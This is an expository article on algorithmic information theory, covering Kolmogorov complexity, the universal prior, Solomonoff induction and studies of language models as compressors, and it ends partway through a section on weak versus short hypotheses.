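# Algorithmic information theory, machine intelligence and the compressibility of goals

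## Description length, incompressibility and the universal prior

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The objects are strings of symbols, usually zeros and ones, so the measure applies to anything that can be encoded as a string, such as a picture, a proof or a table of choices. Claude Shannon's older information theory deals with the average output of a random source, whereas the algorithmic theory assigns a number to each individual object. Researchers have since used that number to define machine intelligence, to ask what it means for a system to have a goal, and to prove limits on what any computable mind can predict. This work relies on two quantities that are easy to confuse: the length of an object's shortest description, and the number of bits the object saves when it is used to describe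 something else. A law of physics may fit on one line and still save an enormous number of bits in describing a table of observations, while a long record of coin tosses has a long description and saves almost nothing in describing anything else.

Three people reached the idea independently in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff (1964) wanted a general method of prediction, Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) wanted a measure of information, and Gregory Chaitin (1966) wanted an account of randomness, as Bédard recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff published first. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made it so around 1970, according to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

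### Two strings and a machine

A million tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, are as likely to produce a million zeros as any other particular string. Each has probability 2^-1,000,000, so probability alone gives no reason to treat the string of zeros differently from a string recorded from actual tosses. But a short phrase completely describes the string of zeros, while no short phrase seems to describe the recorded tosses. Measuring this difference requires a fixed description language, and algorithmic information theory uses a computer's programming language.

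A universal machine is a fixed computer that can run any program. Bédard's version has three tapes: a program tape that it reads once from left to right, a work tape for its calculations, and an output tape. Programs must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine halts after reading a program's last bit and reads no further. No end marker or blank space shows it where to stop. No valid program can therefore be the beginning of another, because the machine would already have halted at the end of the shorter one. For example, one machine could have 0, 10, 110 and 111 as programs, but it could not have both 0 and 01. Any such set of programs obeys Kraft's inequality, which means that the sum of 2^-l over the programs' lengths l is at most 1. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The inequality holds because a fraction 2^-l of all endless coin-toss sequences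 begin with a given program of l bits, and no sequence can begin with two different programs from the set.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the universal machine print x and halt. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine starts with y on its work tape.

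A program for the million zeros needs a loop and the number one million, which has 20 binary digits. One simple self-delimiting code for that number is twenty ones, a zero to end the count, and then the 20 digits, for a total of 41 bits. So K of the string of zeros is at most 41 bits plus the fixed length of the loop. The obvious program for the coin tosses contains the string itself, preceded by its length to mark where it stops, and takes 1,000,041 bits plus a fixed print instruction. Conditional complexity can be small even when K is large. If x is the coin-toss string and y is x with every bit flipped, then K(x) may be near a million while K(x|y) is only the length of an instruction to flip each bit back.

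### What a change of machine can alter

Every number above depends on the choice of machine. The invariance theorem limits the damage, and its proof is short. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run any program, some program for U works as an interpreter for V: it reads whatever follows it as a program for V and does what V would have done. Let c be the interpreter's length. Now take the shortest program for x on V and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a program for x on U, and therefore

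K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

An interpreter in the other direction, of length c′, gives the reverse inequality, so the two complexities differ by at most the larger of c and c′. This bound, called the invariance constant, does not depend on x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) make the same argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, with LISP and Java as the two languages and a compiler as the interpreter.

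The theorem puts no limit on how large the constant can be. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starting with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and when a program begins with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but on it K(s) is 1, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits. This does not contradict the theorem, because an interpreter for the second machine has to contain s, so the constant for this pair is about a million. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) mentions the reverse case, a tailor-made language in which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string.

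*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. This expectation depends on which computers people find reasonable, and nobody has derived it from the theory. Müller looked for a principled way to rule out rigged machines, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. The method uses a random walk from each universal machine to the machines it emulates, and considers the share of time the walk spends at each machine in the long run. Over the set of all machines, these shares never stabilize. Müller argues that any other attempt must fail too, because relabeling the output strings always gives an equally good machine with different complexities.

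A disagreement of a few hundred bits between machines hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but for a string of fifty bits it is longer than the string itself. A single short object therefore has no meaningful complexity independent of the choice of machine. Grünwald and Vitányi regard a statement that K of a particular string equals some number as not very meaningful on its own. A difference in complexity between two objects is meaningful when it is larger than any plausible machine-dependent constant.

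### Most strings have no short description

How likely is it that the coin-toss string has a program much shorter than itself? There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of possible programs shorter than n − c bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1,

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2^c of the strings can be shortened by more than c bits. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in 1,048,576 by more than 20. Anyone who tosses a coin a million times can be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the resulting string has a complexity of at least 999,980.

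A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Nearly all strings are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than strings and each program has only one output. This argument assumes nothing else about the machine, so it also holds on Müller's rigged machine, which gives one string a very short program and makes the shortest program for every other string one bit longer. The choice of machine affects which strings have short programs, but the number of such strings can never exceed the number of short programs.

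Any rare and easily stated property makes a string compressible. Bédard asks students about a string with exactly as many ones as zeros. Among strings of a million bits, roughly 1 in 1,250 has exactly 500,000 ones. Such a string can be specified by its position in a list of all such strings, which takes about 10 bits fewer than the string itself, not counting the fixed instructions for recovering the string. An exactly even split is a slight regularity, even though it sounds typical of a fair coin, because a million flips usually miss it by a few hundred.

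### Why no program computes K

Berry's paradox, a puzzle about descriptions in English, can be turned into a proof about K. Bédard's version is "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". English has finitely many phrases of twenty syllables or fewer, so some numbers have no such description, and one of them is the smallest. But the quoted phrase has nineteen syllables and seems to describe that number. In English one can blame the vagueness of "described", but that vagueness disappears when the descriptions are programs.

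No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. Build a larger program around it that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds one million. Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. If the threshold of one million takes 41 bits to write and everything else takes 10,000, then a program of 10,041 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises if the program for K is longer, because the number of bits needed to write a threshold B grows only as twice the logarithm of B, so a high enough B always exceeds the length of the whole program.

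Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), namely the program's length. To improve the bound, one can run all programs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and record each one that halts with x as its output. The shortest length found so far never increases and eventually reaches K(x). But one cannot in general know when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether it will ever halt. Grünwald and Vitányi quote a remark by Barron and Cover about this: "You know, but you do not know you know". Ordinary file compression also gives upper bounds, though cruder ones, provided that one counts the length of the decompressor too.

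No comparable procedure gives lower bounds on K. If a program could certify correct lower bounds of any size, the Berry search could use it in place of K. The search would print the first string certified to have complexity above a million bits, which leads to the same contradiction. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem applies this argument to formal proofs. The counting argument shows that most long strings are complex, but it doesn't show that any particular string is. Failing to compress a string is therefore only weak evidence that it has no pattern.

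### Information about something else

So far the question has been how long an object's own description is. Algorithmic mutual information measures how much one object helps in describing another. Write p_x for the shortest program that prints x. The information in x about y is

I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|p_x),

the number of bits saved in describing y when the shortest description of x is already at hand. The definition conditions on p_x rather than on x because p_x also reveals K(x), through its length, and nobody can in general compute K(x) from x. The difference is at most logarithmic. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, keep careful track of it because it allows an exact rule of addition: up to a constant, K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|p_x), where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. From this rule it follows that I(x:y) equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), again up to a constant, and so x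 carries as much information about y as y does about x. If y copies the first half of a million coin tosses and continues with 500,000 fresh ones, the mutual information is almost certainly close to 500,000 bits in both directions.

Can a clever analysis increase the information that data carry about a target? By very little, unless the analysis is itself long. Gács and colleagues first prove a triangle inequality. To describe y by way of an intermediate object z costs no less than to describe it directly:

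K(y|p_x) ≤ K(z|p_x) + K(y|p_z) + constant.

Now let x be the data, y the target and z = f(x) the output of a program f that analyses the data. Getting from p_x to f(x) takes at most K(f) bits and a constant, since one can run p_x to recover x and then apply f. Put this into the triangle inequality, subtract both sides from K(y), and the result is

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + constant.

A program of 1,000 bits can therefore add at most about 1,000 bits of information about the target, however large the data. The program f can reach this bound without using the data, by printing a copy of y that its author wrote into it, but the extra information then comes from the author. A randomised procedure can also gain information by chance, but Gács and colleagues show that the probability of gaining d bits is at most about 2^-d, up to a constant factor, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits.

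Shannon's theory has a corresponding law with no term for the description of the processing rule f, because it concerns averages over random variables. Both laws measure information in bits, regardless of how much computation is needed to extract it. For example, someone who has an encrypted letter and its key gains no information about the text by decrypting it, even though nobody could read the letter otherwise.

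### The universal prior

Solomonoff's route to the subject began with a thought experiment about chance. Let coin tosses supply the bits on the program tape. A given program of l bits then turns up with probability 2^-l, and the probability that the machine prints x is the sum of these weights over every program for x:

P(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the length of p. This assignment of weights to programs, and through them to strings, is the universal prior. It depends on self-delimiting programs. Bédard shows that without them the sum is infinite, because one could pad a program with any number of idle bits and count each padded version again. With them, Kraft's inequality keeps the total over all strings at or below 1. The total in fact falls short of 1, because some programs never halt and their weight goes to no string, and for this reason mathematicians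 call P a semimeasure instead of a probability distribution.

The shortest program for x contributes 2^-K(x) to the sum, so P(x) is at least that large. It might seem that a string with very many longish programs could have a much higher probability than its shortest program suggests. The coding theorem rules this out. For every string x,

K(x) = −log P(x) + constant,

with the logarithm to base 2 and a constant that does not depend on x. To prove it, run all programs in rotation and keep a running total, for each string, of the weight of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever a string's total first reaches a new power of two, 2^-k, reserve a fresh codeword of k + 1 bits for that string. The weights of the codewords reserved for x add up to no more than P(x), so all the codewords together obey Kraft's inequality and there is room for every one of them. A machine can repeat this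 construction and look up a codeword in it. The last codeword reserved for x has about −log P(x) bits, and the universal machine can run the whole scheme for a fixed extra charge. For example, suppose that 2^20 different programs of 120 bits each print the same string. Their joint weight is 2^-100, and so the string must also have a program of about 100 bits, plus the constant.

The word "universal" refers to a further property. Let Q be any probability distribution that a program can compute. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* puts it in a theorem, P(x) is at least Q(x) times 2^-K(Q), up to a constant factor. In terms of lengths,

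K(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + K(Q) + constant.

Here −log Q(x) is the code length of x under Q, the number of bits the best code for Q needs for x. Compared with the universal code, a code built for one source can therefore save at most the number of bits needed to specify that source. The bound on total prediction error for Solomonoff induction, which is prediction by Bayes' rule from the universal prior, follows from this. The choice of machine matters here as it does for K, except that an additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative factor in P. The string s has a probability above one half on Müller's rigged machine and about 2^-1,000,000 on the ordinary machine.

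### Entropy, models, depth and time

Several other measures share the vocabulary of K and answer different questions.

The Shannon entropy of a source is the average of −log P(x) over its outcomes, which is the smallest average number of bits needed to report them. Bédard gives the example of a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. Naming the winner from a list of eight takes 3 bits, but a code with short words for the favourites averages 2 bits, which is the entropy. Entropy depends only on the messages' probabilities, not on their content. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is an enormously complex string. They also state that, for a computable source, the average of K over the outcomes is at least the entropy and exceeds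 it by at most the complexity of the source, plus a constant.

A two-part code splits a description into a model and a residue. The model can be a set S of strings that contains x, and the residue is then the position of x within S, so that K(x) ≤ K(S) + log|S| + constant, where |S| is the number of strings in S. For example, if x has a million bits, of which exactly 250,000 are ones, S can be the set of all such strings. Two numbers, which take 78 bits in the notation used above, specify S, and the position of x within S takes about 811,000 bits, so the two-part code saves about 189,000 bits. Under the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best theory is the one for which the two parts have the smallest sum. A vague model leaves a long residue, and an elaborate model takes many bits to describe, so minimizing the sum guards against fitting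 noise. In practice, statisticians replace K with computable codes and restrict the models to a manageable class.

The total length of a two-part description does not determine where structure ends and noise begins. The set containing only x can always serve as the model, leaving no residue, and the total is still within a constant of K(x). Sophistication resolves this by taking the length of the shortest model part among the two-part descriptions whose total is close to K(x). A coin-toss string has high complexity but low sophistication, because "all strings of this length" is already an adequate model and, in the words of *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), "the description of the structure of a random string is empty". *Meaningful Information* restricts models to functions that halt on every input. Without some such restriction, the universal machine itself could serve as a fixed-length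 model for every string, and sophistication would always be negligible. Gács and colleagues prove that some rare strings are highly sophisticated, meaning that no adequate model is much simpler than the string itself.

Logical depth measures the computational work needed to produce a string x. In the slides of *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend* (2018), Charles Bennett of IBM defines it as the least running time among programs for x that are themselves incompressible to within s bits. The number s is a significance level, meaning that every faster way to produce x uses a program with at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. Changing the machine can multiply depth by a factor but only adds a constant to K, according to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015). *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013)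 links depth, which is a time, to sophistication, which is a length, through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest finite running time of any program of a given length. Up to small differences in precision, a string's depth and the Busy Beaver value of its sophistication are upper bounds on each other.

Levin's complexity Kt accounts for both program length and running time. It is the smallest value of |p| + log t over all programs p that print x, where t is the number of steps that p takes. Unlike K, it is computable. A program that contains x literally gives an upper bound b, and any better program must be shorter than b bits and halt within 2^b steps, so a finite but hopelessly long search would find the minimum. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) notes that Kolmogorov had already proposed time-bounded complexity at the end of his founding paper.

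The first million binary digits of pi are a third string of the same length to compare with the zeros and the coin tosses.

| Measure | Million zeros | Million coin tosses | First million bits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length under a fair-coin source | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| K | at most 41 bits plus a loop | about 1,000,000 bits | at most 41 bits plus a routine for pi |
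| Sophistication | very low | very low | low: no more than K |
| Logical depth | shallow | shallow | deeper |
| Time charge in Kt | about 20 bits | about 20 bits | about 40 bits with a simple method |

The binary digits of pi look like coin tosses in statistical tests. If the only models allowed are coins of various biases, a fair coin fits the first million bits best, all million bits remain in the residue, and the string appears to be noise. A two-part code that allows arbitrary programs as models can use a short routine that computes pi, which leaves no residue. The Kolmogorov complexity K of the string is small for the same reason. But a string of zeros also has a short program, and K differs between the two strings only by the extra length of the routine for pi.

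Depth does separate them. The definition excludes a program that contains the digits literally, which would print them in about a million steps, because nearly all of its million bits are redundant. The remaining programs have to calculate the digits. No one has proved how much work this must take, but fast methods for pi are known, so the depth is probably modest. The work adds little to Kt. A simple method might take 10^12 steps, the square of a million, which adds about 40 bits, compared with 20 for printing a million zeros. Running time becomes important to Kt only for programs that run astronomically long. A run of 2^1,000 steps adds 1,000 bits, however short the program is.

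## Prediction as compression

The code length of an outcome, −log Q(x), is also a standard score for predictions. A sequential predictor reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Its log loss on a symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and about 0.15 bits for 9/10. The probability of the whole string, Q(x), is the product of the probabilities given to its symbols, so the losses add up to −log Q(x). A predictor's total log loss is therefore the number of bits that the best code based on it uses for the string.

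### Turning a predictor into a compressor

A well-predicted symbol needs only a fraction of a bit, but a file has a whole number of bits. Rounding every symbol up to a full bit would lose most of the benefit of good predictions. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by encoding the whole string as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which a weather forecast can illustrate.

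Suppose a forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 3/4 every day, and the next four days are dry, dry, rainy and dry. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower three quarters to dry weather and the upper quarter to rain. The first dry day narrows the interval to 0–0.75 and the second to 0–0.5625. The rainy day narrows it to its top quarter, 0.4219–0.5625, and the last dry day to 0.4219–0.5273. The width of the final interval, about 0.1055, is the probability of the sequence, 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4. All binary fractions that begin 0.0111 lie between 0.4375 and 0.5, inside the final interval, so the encoder can send the four bits 0111.

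The decoder needs the same forecaster to rebuild the intervals. At each step, it checks which part contains the number to recover the weather. The total log loss here is 3.25 bits, and the code takes 4. In general, the code is longer than the total log loss by less than 2 bits, however long the string is.

Bad predictions make the code longer. Over 1,000 days of which 750 are dry, this forecaster's total log loss is about 811 bits. A forecaster who always says 1/2 needs 1,000 bits. One who gives dry weather a probability of only 1/4 needs about 1,604, more than a plain list of the weather would take. The average loss is called the cross-entropy, and developers minimize the same quantity when they train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that the compression a language model achieves with arithmetic coding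 depends almost entirely on the quality of its probabilities.

A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding a symbol to a file makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, that symbol gets a weight of 2^-3, and the weights of all possible symbols together give a prediction. Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip in this way to complete half-finished rows of photographs. The results were incoherent and noisier than those of a language model.

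### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts by Bayes' rule from the universal prior. The programs no longer need to halt, since a source may produce data forever. Let M(x) be the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x. After x, the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), the share of M(x) that comes from programs whose output continues with b. Up to constant factors, M is also a weighted average of all computable predictors, in which a predictor with a program of l bits has weight 2^-l. M therefore covers random sources as well as deterministic ones.

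A mixture of three programs, with lengths made up for the example, shows how this works. The first repeats 01 forever and is 10 bits long. The second prints 0101 and then only zeros, and is 14 bits long. The third gives every bit a probability of 1/2 and is 6 bits long. The prior weights 2^-10, 2^-14 and 2^-6 are in the ratio 16 : 1 : 256. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit. Suppose the data are 01010101.

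| Bits seen so far | Weight of "repeat 01" | Weight of "0101, then zeros" | Weight of coin | Probability that the alternation continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 1 | 256 | 53% |
| 0101 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 76% |
| 01010 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 80% |
| 010101 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 90% |
| 01010101 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 97% |

The coin starts with the most weight because its program is the shortest, but its weight halves with every bit. The sixth bit rules out the program that switches to zeros. If that bit had been 0, it would have ruled out the alternating program instead, and the coin would have had four fifths of the remaining weight.

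The mixture's total log loss over these eight bits is 4.0 bits. It will never exceed 4.1 bits, however long the alternation continues, because the alternating program began with 16/273 of the weight and keeps all of it. If the mixture included every program, the limit would be 10 bits, the length of the alternating program.

The general error bound follows from the same observation. Let μ be the true source, which must be computable. Like the universal prior P, the mixture M gives every string at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. This property is called dominance, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives its bounds from it. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of M exceeds that of the true source by at most K(μ) bits. The expected excess on a single bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. A standard inequality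 states that the squared difference between two probabilities for a bit is at most (ln 2)/2 times this divergence. Adding up over all the bits gives

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the bound in this form, counting only the error in the probability of a 0. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) also counts the equal error in the probability of a 1, so its bound is twice as large.

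For a source with a 100-bit program, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 35. An error of 0.1 in a probability contributes 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500. The bound doesn't restrict when errors occur. For example, a short program can print a million zeros and then switch to ones, and Solomonoff induction would almost certainly get the first 1 wrong.

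The argument is even simpler for a deterministic source with a program of N bits. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit makes at most N errors, because each error removes at least half of the remaining programs' total weight, which starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below the true program's weight of 2^-N. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) obtains a looser limit, about 1.4 errors per bit of the program, from a theorem that also covers random sources.

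These guarantees assume only that the source is computable, but no program can compute M. A computable substitute that succeeds on every source up to a given complexity must itself be complex. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes how to predict efficiently if a time-bounded version of K can be estimated efficiently. The choice of universal machine can also add a constant to K(μ), and so to the bound. Some researchers worry that the mixture includes programs that simulate agents with goals of their own.

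### From compression to intelligence

The Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded in 2006, rewards people who compress a file of Wikipedia text better than anyone before them. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the prize's premise as the equivalence of compression and intelligence. The argument is that someone who understands a text or a process can predict it better than someone who does not. Since better predictions give shorter codes, the length of the code would then measure understanding.

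It is a theorem that good predictions can be turned into short codes, and it is plausible for most subjects that understanding leads to good predictions. Together, these claims imply only that understanding leads to compression. Inferring understanding from compression also requires that nothing else leads to compression.

One counterexample is a lookup table, such as a decompressor that contains the entire Wikipedia file and prints it on receiving a single bit. Such a table saves nothing if the length of the decompressor is also counted, as it is in the definition of K. One can also test a compressor on text that people wrote after the compressor was finished. A table of every possible 100-character text, using 26 letters and a space, would need about 10^143 entries, so a program of realistic size that compresses new text must rely on regularities in the text. The argument doesn't settle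 whether using regularities amounts to understanding.

A long code doesn't imply a lack of understanding, because the data may be noisy. Someone who knows everything about a fair coin still needs a million bits to record a million tosses. The relevant measure is how far the code exceeds the shortest possible one, and nobody can compute that minimum in general. The number of bits saved also doesn't reflect the importance of what was understood. A novel of 500,000 characters takes about half a million bits at 1 bit per character. A reader who has worked out which of eight suspects is the murderer saves 3 bits when the name appears, and a slightly better model of the author's punctuation could easily save more.

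Finally, a compressor only predicts. A perfect predictor of amateur chess games gives high probabilities to the blunders that amateurs make. Choosing good moves also requires a goal and a way to compare actions. Predicting the effects of an action can require information that passive data lack, because two mechanisms may produce the same observations and differ only when someone intervenes. Compression therefore measures at most one component of intelligence, and only when the test counts the compressor's length or uses new data.

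### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They combined it with arithmetic coding and applied it to 1 gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grey-scale image patches, recorded speech and random data. The model received the data in 2,048-byte pieces, with no memory of earlier pieces. For comparison, they ran general-purpose compressors on the whole files and trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the first tenth of the Wikipedia text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

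| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images and speech better than the specialized formats PNG and FLAC, even though it was trained on text. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech.) The small transformer more than doubled the size of everything except Wikipedia, because it gave very low probabilities to what came next. No compressor shrank the random data, as expected from the counting argument.

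The last column accounts for the size of the decompressor. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file. By this measure the small transformer was the best compressor in the table, and Chinchilla would need terabytes of data to compete. In prequential coding, by contrast, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it on the data as they arrive, so the description consists of the training program and the losses during training. The parameters add nothing to its length, because the receiver can recompute them. Delétang and colleagues did not run this test at scale, because both sides would have had to repeat the expensive training.

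In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a model size at which transformers remain competitive when their parameters are included in the compressed size. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image and audio data. Even small models could learn to compress several kinds of data, but unlike large language models, they generally did poorly on kinds missing from their training. Chinchilla's ability to compress a broad range of data therefore seems to depend on its large scale, which also makes its score very poor when the parameters are counted.

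Language models that compress text better also tend to perform better on other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen to postdate the models' training data as far as possible, and gave every model the same limited amount of preceding text. In each of the three areas, the average benchmark score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95.

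This relationship is strong across models of different sizes and designs, but it is a correlation, and more training data and computation could improve compression and benchmark scores independently. The study left out poorly trained models, whose results are noisy, and its main comparison covered only base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues note that models trained further in this way are no longer general-purpose compressors. The leading models of 2026 have all had a great deal of this training, so their bits per character on web text may be a poor guide to their abilities.

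### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

A network that minimizes log loss can in principle learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture. Suppose the training sequences come from many sources and aren't labeled by source. The predictions with the lowest average log loss are then those of a mixture in which each source's prior weight is its frequency in training. If the sources are random programs, with weight 2^-l for a program of length l, that mixture is Solomonoff's.

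Grau-Moya and colleagues put this into practice by generating random programs in a language with seven instructions, running each for up to 1,000 steps, and training several types of network on outputs of up to 256 symbols. The ideal predictor is uncomputable, so they compared the networks with an upper bound on its log loss, which they obtained by shortening each generating program. All the networks had lower losses than this bound without seeing the programs, although the bound is loose. Larger networks had lower losses, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. For a simpler family of random sources, the optimal predictor can be computed, and the largest transformer matched it.

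Training on program outputs also gave transformers a small improvement on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. However, transformers trained directly on the simpler sources or on the algorithmic tasks failed on longer sequences of 1,024 symbols. Solomonoff induction has no such limit on length, and Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their networks have its universality.

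Ordinary language models learn from human writing, not from random programs, but Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that the same reasoning applies. They say that predicting the next token across a rich enough range of tasks trains a model to infer the current task from its context, and that this amounts to algorithmic compression.

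In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject this conclusion. Log loss rewards a model for reproducing the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is, and contains no term that favours short programs. In the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the preference for short programs came from the data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction, but deny that the training objective alone makes it do so. The two sides disagree mainly about how closely human text resembles a mixture of programs weighted by length, and less about the mathematics.

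Zenil and colleagues also tested how well 26 language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 always needs at most log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits more than the code. On each model's worst sequence, the excess over the code after 24 digits was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. Over 256 digits, the excess settled at about 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for three others that the researchers followed.

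The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 0.10. A universal mixture could instead give the simple code a weight of 1 in 10,000, which would allow an excess of about 13.3 bits, so the three models that settled are compatible with such a mixture. The models that kept falling behind are better evidence for Zenil and colleagues, at least over this range. But the format of the test affected some of the results. The researchers discarded any probability a model gave to outputs other than the three digits, which was up to 83 per cent for one model. Putting spaces between the digits substantially changed a separate measure of how the models' losses varied with program length.

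Another of their experiments tested whether a predictor could recover the program behind a sequence. Each of 48 hidden programs produced a string of bits. The predictors saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer got 54 per cent of these right, barely more than chance, and never recovered the whole continuation. Methods that searched a list of 11,250 candidate programs got between 64 and 75 per cent right and recovered the whole continuation in up to 37.5 per cent of cases. The comparison heavily favours the search methods, because their list contained the answer and the transformer was trained only on the 16 bits. It is weak evidence about large language models that can write and run programs. Zenil and colleagues exempt systems that build and test explicit models, and they count Fable and Astra, two recent systems from leading developers, as steps in that direction.

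Good average results do not guarantee good predictions for every source, as a theorem in Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026) shows. If a predictor's average total log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over sources by prior weight, is at most (ln 2) × η. But for a single source of prior weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w.

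The proof relies on opening strings that are rare under the mixture. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million, and the approximate predictor assigns probabilities of 1/2 to each of the 10,000 bits that follow it. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss in one case in a million, or 0.01 bits on average. But if a source always begins with that string, all 10,000 predictions are useless. For a source with a 20-bit description, whose weight is about one in a million, the exact predictor's total squared error is at most about 7, while the approximate predictor's can run into the thousands. A language model can therefore be very close to the ideal on average and still lack the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction universal, which covers every computable source. Li and Teng show that giving a rare family of tasks a larger share of the training data improves the guarantee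 for that family.

### Weak hypotheses against short ones

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Michael Timothy Bennett, 2023) challenges the link between compression and generalization. (Charles Bennett, who defined logical depth, is a different person.) A hypothesis is weak if it rules out little. Michael Bennett uses a formal system with a finite language and defines a hypothesis's weakness as the number of statements in that language that extend it. The hypothesis "all things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it rules out almost everything. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the known cases, so that explanations are "no more specific than necessary".

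The proof works by counting tasks. Suppose there are ten possible decisions in situations the learner has not yet met, and every combination of them is equally likely to be the set of correct ones. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible tasks. A hypothesis that allows three of the ten decisions generalizes to 2^3 = 8 of these tasks, and one that allows six generalizes to 2^6 = 64. The weaker hypothesis is therefore more likely to generalize, whatever its length.

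Bennett also compared the two rules in an experiment with binary addition and multiplication. Each complete task had 16 strings, each with four bits of input and four of output. A program saw some of the strings, chose either the weakest or the shortest hypothesis that fitted them, and then had to reconstruct all 16 with one bit position missing. The table shows how often it succeeded completely.

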